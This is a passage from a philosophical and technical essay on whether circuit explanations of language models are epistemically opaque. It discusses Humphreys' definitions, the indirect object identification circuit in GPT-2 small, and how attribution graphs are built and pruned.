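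Durán and Formanek argue that we are justified in believing an opaque simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and that we can find out whether it is reliable without surveying it. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results agree with measurements. They can also check whether very different models give the same result, look at the track record of similar simulations, and consult experts. These are good ways to decide whether to believe a forecast, but they are less useful for explaining why the forecast came out as it did, which is the kind of question a circuit explanation is supposed to answer.

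The definition is also hard to apply to neural networks. A simulation has a standard of correctness, because its results should follow from the equations of the model. A neural network's output also follows from its weights, but hardly anyone doubts that the computer multiplied correctly. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes trained networks as mathematically fully transparent yet largely unintelligible, because in general nobody can interpret the mathematics in terms of the subject matter. Humphreys later used a different term for deep neural networks, "representational opacity". According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), part of the problem is that no one can tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions about. This problem would remain even if someone could check every multiplication and so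 remove the opacity that Durán and Formanek define.

### The granularity dilemma

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds two things unclear in Humphreys' definition. The first is whether knowing an element of the process means knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. The second is how finely to divide the process, which Beisbart thinks poses a dilemma.

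A climate simulation can count as one computation that solves a set of equations, as a series of computations, one for each moment of simulated time, or as a vast number of single additions and multiplications. If the elements are large, they are clearly relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can know at least their results. If they are small, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the scientist may know all the relevant elements, in which case the simulation isn't opaque. Humphreys can't solve this problem by letting each agent's interests determine what is relevant, because a simulation would then be transparent to anyone who didn't care how it worked.

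Beisbart acknowledges that Durán and Formanek's version avoids the dilemma. If the aim is to check the computation by hand, dividing it into large elements doesn't help, because nobody can check a large element without going through the small ones inside it. But Beisbart thinks this focus on checking makes the definition too narrow, because it describes a problem that engineers already know as verification and leaves out the difficulty of understanding why a result arises, which is central to his own account.

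The dilemma also arises for a transformer. In a network with 12 layers, a researcher can learn what each layer received and what it added, but these are long lists of numbers that explain very little. At the level of single multiplications, there are far too many elements, and hardly any of them matter individually. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that even if a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, one would have a mountain of computer tape and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Attention heads and features are attempts to find units between these extremes, large enough to mean something and small enough to explain how the network reaches its output. Whether they are the right units is an empirical question that a definition of opacity cannot settle.

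### Degrees of opacity

Both definitions treat opacity as something a process either has or lacks, though Humphreys notes that one could also define partial opacity. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. The same process can be more opaque to a beginner than to an expert, and more opaque to the expert today than next year. Two processes can also differ in how opaque they are to the same person. Learning can reduce essential opacity only down to a limit set by the agent's nature.

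San Pedro's example is a swinging pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, its motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Scientists usually solve this equation numerically, with a computer. But for small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, and after that substitution the equation has a simple solution for a pendulum released from rest at an angle θ₀:

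θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t).

A student who knows some calculus can check this in a few lines. Expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one, although the transparent one is accurate only for small swings. θ exceeds sin θ by about half a per cent at 10 degrees and by about 21 per cent at 60 degrees.

San Pedro considers the objection that the simplification only moves the opacity into the expert knowledge that justifies the simplification. This isn't very worrying for the pendulum, because anyone can compare θ with sin θ, but it is more worrying for circuits. Researchers who prune a graph replace a process that nobody can follow with a smaller one that might be understandable, assuming that the parts they removed matter little. Nobody can check that assumption by hand, and the evidence for it comes from further computations on the same network.

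Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, denies that large programs have to be opaque and blames bad design when they are. Good software engineers divide a program into modules with clear boundaries, so that they can find and correct errors in one module without tracing every possible path through the program. Newman cites a study of a large, long-lived software system in which defects that spanned several components needed more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release.

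Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides the inside of a module from its users. Their disagreement with Newman may be smaller than it seems, since he claims only that nobody needs to know every detail of a well-designed program, not that anyone does. If he is right, the hidden details aren't relevant to most users, so Humphreys' definition doesn't require those users to know them.

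Newman's remedy doesn't work directly for neural networks, because their internal division of labour comes from training rather than design. In a standard transformer, every component can read the sum of what all earlier components have written. This resembles what Newman, following other philosophers of climate science, calls "fuzzy modularity", in which the parts of a program interact so much that it is hard to say where one ends and another begins. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, which are built to have few connections, are perhaps the nearest thing to designing a network that people can survey. But Newman's argument gives a reason to doubt that size alone makes something opaque, because a large circuit that divided into nearly separate parts would be much easier to follow than a smaller one in which everything affected everything else.

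### How long checking would take

Rough arithmetic shows how differently the definitions apply to a network and to a circuit. The illustrative figures below assume that a network needs about one multiplication per parameter to process one token, and that a person can do one multiplication a second, examine a node of a graph in five minutes, and examine an edge in one minute. The smaller network has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The 236 nodes come from Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph, and the 20,000 edges come from the earlier 300-node example.

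| What the person works through | Without a break | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| One token in a network with 124 million parameters | about 4 years | about 17 years |
| One token in a network with 100 billion parameters | about 3,200 years | about 13,000 years |
| 236 nodes | about 20 hours | half a week |
| 20,000 edges | about 333 hours | a little over 8 weeks |

No one could work through the larger network. The smaller one is less clear, because someone could spend half a career on a single token. But a prompt of 15 tokens would take about 59 years without a break, and researchers usually want to explain a behaviour that appears on many prompts. A thousand people dividing the work perfectly could finish one token in about a day and a half. Humphreys speaks of what no human *or group of humans* can do, so it matters whether the agent is a person or an organisation.

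Examining all the nodes and edges would take one person about nine weeks. Anthropic reported in March 2025, however, that understanding the circuits its method revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A few hours is too little time to examine hundreds of nodes at five minutes each, let alone thousands of edges, so the researchers presumably followed the strongest paths and did not examine most of the graph.

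The figures suggest that a large network can be essentially opaque to a person while a pruned circuit taken from it is not. If so, the circuit must be hard to understand for a different reason, namely that it is hard to grasp how its parts work together. But there are several ways to dispute this conclusion.

### Whether the circuit escapes

The comparison counts multiplications for the network but nodes and edges for the circuit. The network would look small if we counted its layers, and the circuit would look large if we counted its multiplications. A person can read an edge's label and strength in a minute, but can't recalculate the strength in that time. Even the simplest contribution to an edge requires multiplying two long lists of numbers, entry by entry. With 1,000 numbers in each list, that takes about 17 minutes by hand, or nearly three working years for 20,000 edges. This assumes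 we already know how active each feature is, which we can find out only by running the network.

So a person can survey the circuit only by trusting the computer for the numbers. This seems acceptable, because the graph is meant to show why the network produced its output, and a person who doubts the arithmetic can repeat it on another machine. Each number, like the half-adder, can count as a single step for someone with good reason to trust it. But the example also shows that whether the circuit is surveyable depends on what we count as a step.

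That choice may already assume the answer. If someone who has examined all 236 nodes knows all the relevant elements, then nothing outside the graph is relevant. Ameisen and colleagues give this graph a completeness score of 0.87. The score is the share of influence they can trace to named features rather than error terms, counting pruned nodes as errors. At their default setting, the graph for the same prompt has 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. They call their pruning thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, partly to keep the graphs manageable. The graph's modest size is therefore no evidence that the process in the network has only that many relevant elements.

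This objection is strong against any claim that the circuit makes the *network* transparent, but weaker against the claim that the circuit itself is surveyable. Humphreys' definitions apply to processes, and a graph on a screen isn't a process, so strictly it is neither opaque nor transparent in his sense. Durán and Formanek's version fits better, because we can treat the graph as a justification for a claim about why the network gave a certain output. A person may be able to survey that justification in full even if it is incomplete, just as a reader can check every line of a proof that has a gap.

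Another objection is that the steps that produced the circuit are opaque. Ameisen and colleagues first have to train a second network, whose features stand in for the MLP blocks of the original. They estimate that training one with 5 million features for an original network of 9 billion parameters would take about 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or more than 200 trillion years at one operation a second. Philosophers disagree about whether such training is opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the procedure transparent, since students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it themselves, and regards only the trained network as unsurveyable. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds opacity in the learning process too. Both can be right, because a person may know the rule for adjusting the weights without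 being able to follow what happens over billions of adjustments.

Language models can now do part of the interpretation as well. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model reads descriptions of the 50 most influential features in a graph, sorts them into named supernodes, works through the remaining features in batches of 50, and then merges or drops groups. Annotating a graph with about 585 features costs around 60 cents. On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, the model's groups scored as well as the human groups or slightly better on two automated measures. A reader who accepts the model's groups relies on a network just as opaque as the one under study.

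An explanation can still be trustworthy if its origin is opaque. Nobody needs to survey how a mathematician came up with a proof, because the proof can be checked separately. A circuit can be checked separately by experiments on the network, and Durán and Formanek's appeal to reliability is useful here. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with those their graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put the effects in exactly the right order. This is good evidence that the graphs are broadly right, but some edges must be misleading, and a reader can't tell which ones by looking at the graph. Durán and Formanek admit a similar problem for simulations. The methods that show a simulation to be reliable must be reliable themselves, and they can't say where this chain ends.

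Time can also matter more than the table suggests. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties opacity to whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time to make that decision. He observes that neither users nor engineers can do this for a language model's output as it appears. By this standard, a circuit that takes nine weeks to examine may be transparent to a researcher but opaque to someone who must decide today whether to act on the model's answer.

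Suppose a researcher spends the nine weeks examining every node and edge, and takes good notes. In the ordinary sense of "know", this person could well know all the elements of the circuit, at least with the notes at hand. People know many things they aren't thinking about, and neither of Humphreys' definitions requires anyone to have all the elements in mind at once. Yet the researcher may still not see how the parts together produce the output, much as Beisbart imagines a scientist who has checked every step of a simulation without grasping how the steps are connected. Essential opacity is therefore not enough to establish the argument from size. The argument also needs the premise that a person has to grasp the whole explanation at once, and nothing in Humphreys' definitions supports that premise.

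## Indirect object identification: 26 attention heads and a three-step summary

The best-known circuit explanation of a language model's behaviour is small enough to list in full. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model strongly prefers "Mary", the natural next word, to "John". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

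Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, few enough for a determined reader to memorise. They still introduced the circuit with a three-step summary, which is much easier to remember. The circuit becomes far larger when researchers divide the heads into smaller parts or count the connections between them.

### The sentences and the experiments

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from lists of 20. The names come in two orders. In the example above, the order is Mary, John, John, Mary, which researchers write as ABBA. If the sentence began "When John and Mary went to the store", the order would be BABA.

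The researchers measured performance by subtracting the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. This "logit difference" averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. However, the measure compares only the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, because the sentence could also continue with other words.

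In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used a stricter measure, counting an answer as correct only if the right name was the first word the model produced. On 300 similar sentences, GPT-2 small was correct only 79.7% of the time. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The three-step summary gives no reason to expect the object to matter.

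Wang and colleagues used two kinds of intervention. One was ablation, in which they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar and where names appear, but not about which name occurs twice.

The other intervention, path patching, tests a connection between two components. The researchers run the model on the original sentence, but along one route they substitute the earlier head's output from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. All other heads keep their original outputs. If the logit difference falls sharply, the route matters. Wang and colleagues began at the model's output, found the heads that affected it directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input.

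### One sentence at several levels of description

At the coarsest level, the explanation is a procedure that anyone could follow:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

At the next level, the attention heads fall into seven classes. The table lists what each class does in the example sentence. The first number in each head's label is its layer, counting from 0.

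| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to find "went", which also reveals the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", collect the signal about the repetition and turn the name movers away from "John" |
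| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The three steps correspond only loosely to what these heads do. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by substituting outputs from sentences in which one signal or both were reversed. The results fit a simple formula:

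logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed. With both intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With only the position signal reversed, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The model therefore relies more on a pointer to a place in the sentence than on the name. "Remove John" is a reasonable summary of this, but it would fit just as well if the model relied only on the name.

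Seven classes make 21 possible pairs and 26 heads make 325, by the formula in the first section. Wang and colleagues also count a head separately at each position in the text, since a head that matters at "to" may do nothing useful at "store". A sentence of 16 tokens, for example, has 144 × 16 = 2,304 combinations of head and position. The circuit is 1.1% of the model by that count, but 18% if each head is counted once.

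### How the circuit fared in tests

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10. By their measure of faithfulness, the circuit thus achieved 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and only some of the induction and duplicate token heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference. The other 13 heads are therefore not needed for faithfulness, and Wang and colleagues included them to make the circuit complete.

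To test whether the circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared their scores. If the circuit is complete, its score should stay close to the model's whichever heads are removed. There are about 67 million possible sets of heads, so they tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built head by head by a search for the largest gap. Random sets and whole classes produced small gaps, but the search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. One such set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. These large gaps show that the circuit is incomplete, but Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets that produced them, so they do not know what is missing.

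The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. For every head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution measurable. With the other two duplicate token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60. For backup head 9.0, the largest drop they reported was from 0.45 to 0.41. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, a low threshold that some of the backup heads barely passed.

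Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict that, if the model relies on repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause more mistakes. They tried passages that named both people, added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then stopped just before naming the person John gave something to. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the mistakes. This is good evidence that repetition matters. But the three steps would remove both names and leave nothing to output, whereas the model still ranked "Mary" above "John" in more than three quarters of cases.

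The isolated circuit handles such passages better than the whole model does, which is odd because it is supposed to explain the model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) attributes this advantage to how researchers isolate the circuit. Only the second "John" keeps its connection to the duplicate token heads, so the isolated circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too. Restoring ten edges from the repeated "Mary", while keeping all the original heads, brings the circuit's behavior much closer to the model's. Some of the isolated circuit's success on these passages therefore came from the researchers' choice of which word to leave connected.

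The circuit can also fail on ordinary sentences despite its average faithfulness of 87%. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for inputs from the original task on which the circuit's output was furthest from the model's. The worst cases were much worse than the average, and some involved romantic contexts.

### What the three steps leave out

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup heads, began to do the same job. They kept the eight with the largest effects, using a 2% threshold that they describe as arbitrary, so the total of 26 depends partly on that choice. Only four of the eight closely resemble the ordinary name movers. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to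 depend on any one of them.

The negative name movers attend to the right name and lower its score, so the model would do better on this task without them. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty when it is wrong. Someone who knew only the three steps would have no reason to suspect they exist.

The circuit's largest omission is the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left intact in all their tests. Ablating the first block reversed the model's preference. Ablating any one of the later blocks had little effect, but ablating all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 87% result is therefore for 26 attention heads together with 12 intact MLP blocks, whose contribution the study doesn't explain.

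### From 26 heads to a thousand edges

Later researchers automated the search for circuits and usually reported edges instead of heads. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) represented GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,000 edges, splitting each head into its query, key, value and output and including the MLP blocks. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen amount. One run on this task recovered nine of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and no others.

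Other methods produce circuits of different sizes. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and train the weights to keep as few edges as possible while preserving the model's output. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) run ACDC repeatedly, changing only the order in which it considers the heads within a layer.

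| Circuit for the task in GPT-2 small | Edges |
|---|---|
| The original 26-head circuit in Conmy and colleagues' finer units | 1,041 |
| ACDC circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues used for comparison | about 1,030 |
| Equally faithful circuit from Edge Pruning | about 390 |
| Average ACDC circuit in Chen and colleagues' repeated runs | 353 |
| Average circuit for one prompt, from Franco and colleagues | 154 |

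The first row describes the same circuit as the list of 26 heads. It has more edges than there are pairs of heads because the graph splits each head into several parts and includes the MLP blocks. The other counts aren't strictly comparable, since the methods define edges differently and require different levels of accuracy. Still, almost any method that counts edges gives this modest circuit hundreds of parts to examine. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret, even when those edges are a tiny fraction of the model.

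### Different circuits for the same task

Size is a bigger problem because different methods don't all find the same edges. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that differed as much as possible by penalising their search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. They found one with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The two shared only 96 edges. Over 20 runs, the circuits had just 11 edges in common, compared with 20 when there was no penalty.

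Chen and colleagues conclude that no single circuit is *the* mechanism for the task. Their results are strong evidence against any claim that a search has found the only possible circuit, but weaker evidence that the model normally works in all these ways. They required only that the right name outscore the wrong one, and they set everything outside the circuit to zero. When they instead used Edge Pruning's original objective, matching the model's predictions over its entire vocabulary, the circuits were more alike. The least similar pair shared 34% of its combined edges, compared with 6% when only the answer to the task counted.

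Their smallest circuit usually gives the right answer in isolation, but probably not in the way that the whole model does. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It scores the right name higher 86.7% of the time. But head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which work against the right answer in the whole model. A likely explanation is that the isolated head receives no signal about where to attend, so it spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score of every name. "John" occurs twice, so its score falls more than that of "Mary", the right answer.

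The choice of method matters in newer models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies two search methods to five models and six tasks, including indirect object identification. When the units are heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task have an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One method's circuits for two *different* tasks overlap more, at 0.56. Within a task, circuits made of these large units are fairly stable from prompt to prompt, while circuits made of individual neurons vary much more but are more specific to the task.

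Some of the variation depends on the sentence. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for individual prompts fall into two groups, one for ABBA sentences and one for BABA. Name mover 9.9 appears in both but receives different signals. In BABA sentences, several earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to find it. In ABBA sentences, the right name comes first, and the signals are vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits group by the wording of the sentence rather than the order of the names.

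Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits looked different but worked almost equally well on words of every frequency. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To find out whether a structural difference between two circuits matters, one has to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

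Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for indirect object identification. They made variants of the task, such as one with three people instead of two and one with letters in place of names, and found a circuit for each. In GPT-2 small they compared seven pairs of variants. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits also worked on the other variant, and in the seventh, neither did. One-way transfer might mean only that one mechanism includes the other. But if a single mechanism handled every version of the task, one would expect the circuits to transfer in both directions, and no pair did. So at least some of the variation is more than noise from the search.

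### Whether the three steps survive

Despite these findings, the three steps still describe *what* the model achieves. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the only clue to who will receive the drink is that one of the names is repeated. Any system that answers correctly for both name orders must use this repetition somehow, and the three steps add little to that requirement. This makes them easy to understand, but it also means that a completely different circuit could fit them equally well.

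The three steps are less accurate as a description of *how* the model does this. The evidence on position signals, head 9.9 and the repeated "Mary" suggests that several heads reduce attention to one position relative to another, in ways that depend on the sentence, rather than carrying out a general step that removes duplicated names. A researcher could still call this "removal", but would have to add qualifications that the three-step summary omits.

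The faithfulness, completeness and minimality tests apply to the list of heads, so their results would be the same even if the three steps were wrong. The evidence for what the heads do comes from other experiments. For example, Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names. In more than 95% of samples, the name that a name mover would copy was among the five words it promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They did not complete similar checks for the duplicate token and induction heads, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

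Labels for heads can also be unreliable. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a head that earlier researchers had labelled a previous token head in Pythia-160M's circuit for the same task. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may be right for the sentences those researchers used, but a reader who relies on it elsewhere will often be wrong.

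The seven classes are more useful than the three steps because they support predictions about the inside of the model. Someone who knows the classes can predict that ablating the negative name movers will raise the score and that ablating the ordinary name movers will barely lower it. These predictions don't follow from the three steps, and making them doesn't require remembering all 26 heads or following a thousand edges.

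## Attribution graphs: how hundreds of nodes arise and how they are pruned

In the attribution graph method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, most nodes are features that stand in for the MLP blocks, and the graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attend where they do. This gap is roughly the opposite of the one in the circuit for indirect object identification, which explains what some attention heads do but not what the MLP blocks do. An attribution graph covers only one prompt rather than a whole task, yet it usually starts with thousands of nodes. Researchers reduce it first by a fixed rule and then by hand before they publish a diagram.

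### Replacing the MLP blocks with features

The first step is to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks. Each of its features takes its input from the running sum at one layer and can contribute to the imitated outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. The training penalises the transcoder for outputs that differ from the real ones and for having many features active at once. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, they trained one with 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

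When the transcoder replaced the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers had left out any on which the original model was very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the MLP blocks. The corrected model's output matches the original's exactly, but the corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have no inputs and no interpretation.

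The researchers also fix the attention patterns, so that each head attends exactly as it did when the original model processed the prompt. They do the same for a step that rescales the vectors. After this, a feature's effect on the input of a later feature is proportional to its own activity, and every edge has a simple weight:

edge weight = activity of the source × connecting weight

The connecting weight is the sum of all the direct routes from one feature to the other, including those through attention heads. Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activity of 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes words starting with D. The edge between them then has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the only other edge into the second feature has a weight of −0.6, that feature's total input is 1.4. The weights of the edges into any feature add up exactly to its input.

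With 235 active features per token, a 15-token prompt has roughly 3,500 active features, which form more than 6 million pairs. Many of these pairs can't be connected, because a feature affects only later layers and the same or later positions. Doubling the length of the prompt roughly doubles the number of nodes and quadruples the number of possible edges. With the default settings, pruning typically keeps about one node in ten and one edge in 500, which would leave about 350 of the 3,500 features.

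The transcoder's design also affects the size of the graph. In a simpler design, the per-layer transcoder, each feature contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph reduced them all to features in the first layer. The average path from the prompt to the output was 3.7 steps long in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

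Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they may misrepresent the original model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph leaves out real steps in its computation. Changing the pruning can't restore them, because this simplification happens before pruning.

### Influence and pruning

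To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers estimate how much each one influences the output, both directly and through other nodes. They first drop the signs of the edge weights and rescale them so that the weights of the edges into each node add up to 1. For example, if the output receives edges of 1.4 from feature f1, 0.4 from f2 and −0.2 from f3, the weights without their signs add up to 2, so the rescaled weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

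Suppose also that f1 takes 0.1 of its input from f3 and the rest from a word in the prompt. f3 then affects the output both directly, with a strength of 0.1, and through f1, with a strength of 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. Its total influence is 0.17, slightly less than the 0.2 of f2. If f1 took 0.2 of its input from f3 instead, f3 would have an influence of 0.24 and would rank above f2.

A real graph has far too many routes to list. The researchers put the rescaled weights in a matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. A contains the routes of one step, A² those of two steps, A³ those of three, and so on. The total over all routes is

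B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. In the example, A contributes 0.1 to the influence of f3 on the output and A² contributes 0.07. If there are several likely next tokens, the researchers weight a node's influence on each by that token's probability.

They then rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest, stopping before their combined influence passes 80% of the total. Leaving aside the words of the prompt, the influences of f1, f2 and f3 are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.17, which add up to 1.07. Of this total, f1 has 65%, and f1 and f2 together have 84%, so the published procedure would keep only f1. In a graph with thousands of nodes, it makes little difference whether the node that crosses 80% is kept.

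A second round removes edges. The researchers rescale the weights again among the remaining nodes and score each edge by multiplying its weight by the influence of the node it leads to. An edge into an unimportant node therefore gets a low score even if it supplies most of that node's input. The researchers keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for 98% of the total score.

Counting indirect routes seems worthwhile. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Total influence predicted the change better than the weight of the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity did. But the influence calculation ignores signs, so influence can differ from net effect. In the example, f3 lowers the output directly by 0.1 and may raise it through f1 by 0.07. Its net effect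 would then be only −0.03, although its influence is 0.17.

The total of 1.07 also shows why 80% of the influence isn't 80% of the explanation. When f3 acts through f1, both features get credit for the same route. Ameisen and colleagues say the threshold corresponds only "very roughly" to the share of influence they keep.

### What a reader gains and loses at each size

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to four sizes. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The last column gives the number of possible pairs of nodes.

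| Share of influence to keep | Nodes | Completeness score | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 1,485 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 351 |

The first cuts lower the score much less per node than the later ones. Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers it by 0.04, whereas removing 28 nodes, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

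At a minute per pair, someone could consider every possible connection in the smallest graph in about six hours, compared with 462 hours for the largest. But in the smallest graph, 42% of the influence comes from error nodes or from features that the researchers removed, and the score doesn't show what those features did. Some may have been near-duplicates of features that remain, in which case a reader loses little. Others may have belonged to a separate route to the same answer. The smallest graph's 27 nodes may be enough for a reader who wants to know the main route, but a reader who wants to know whether suppressing that route would stop the model from answering "SG" needs to know about any other routes.

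The completeness score is also generous, because it gives partial credit. Suppose a chain runs three steps from a word to the output, and each node takes 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the output's input goes all the way back to the word. Ameisen and colleagues also report a replacement score, which counts only influence that goes all the way back to a word. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The per-layer graph scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement.

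So two graphs can account for the individual steps about equally well but differ greatly in how much they explain from beginning to end. The replacement score is probably more relevant for someone trying to follow a whole chain of reasoning, but it isn't available for every row of the table.

### From a pruned graph to a published diagram

The diagrams in the published papers are much simpler than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues' main example is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". After pruning the graph, a researcher labels each feature by looking at texts on which it is active and the words it promotes. Features labelled "say D_" promote words that start with D, and those labelled "say _A" promote words with A as the second letter.

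The researcher then groups related features into supernodes, such as the one for "Digital". The "say D_" supernode has six features and the "say _A" supernode has only one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so they made these supernodes by hand.

To draw an arrow between two groups, they add up the input that each feature in the receiving group gets from the sending group. They then average these sums, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside their own group. The finished diagram has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for the right letter in the right position, and these lead to "say DAG" and the output. Other groups represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

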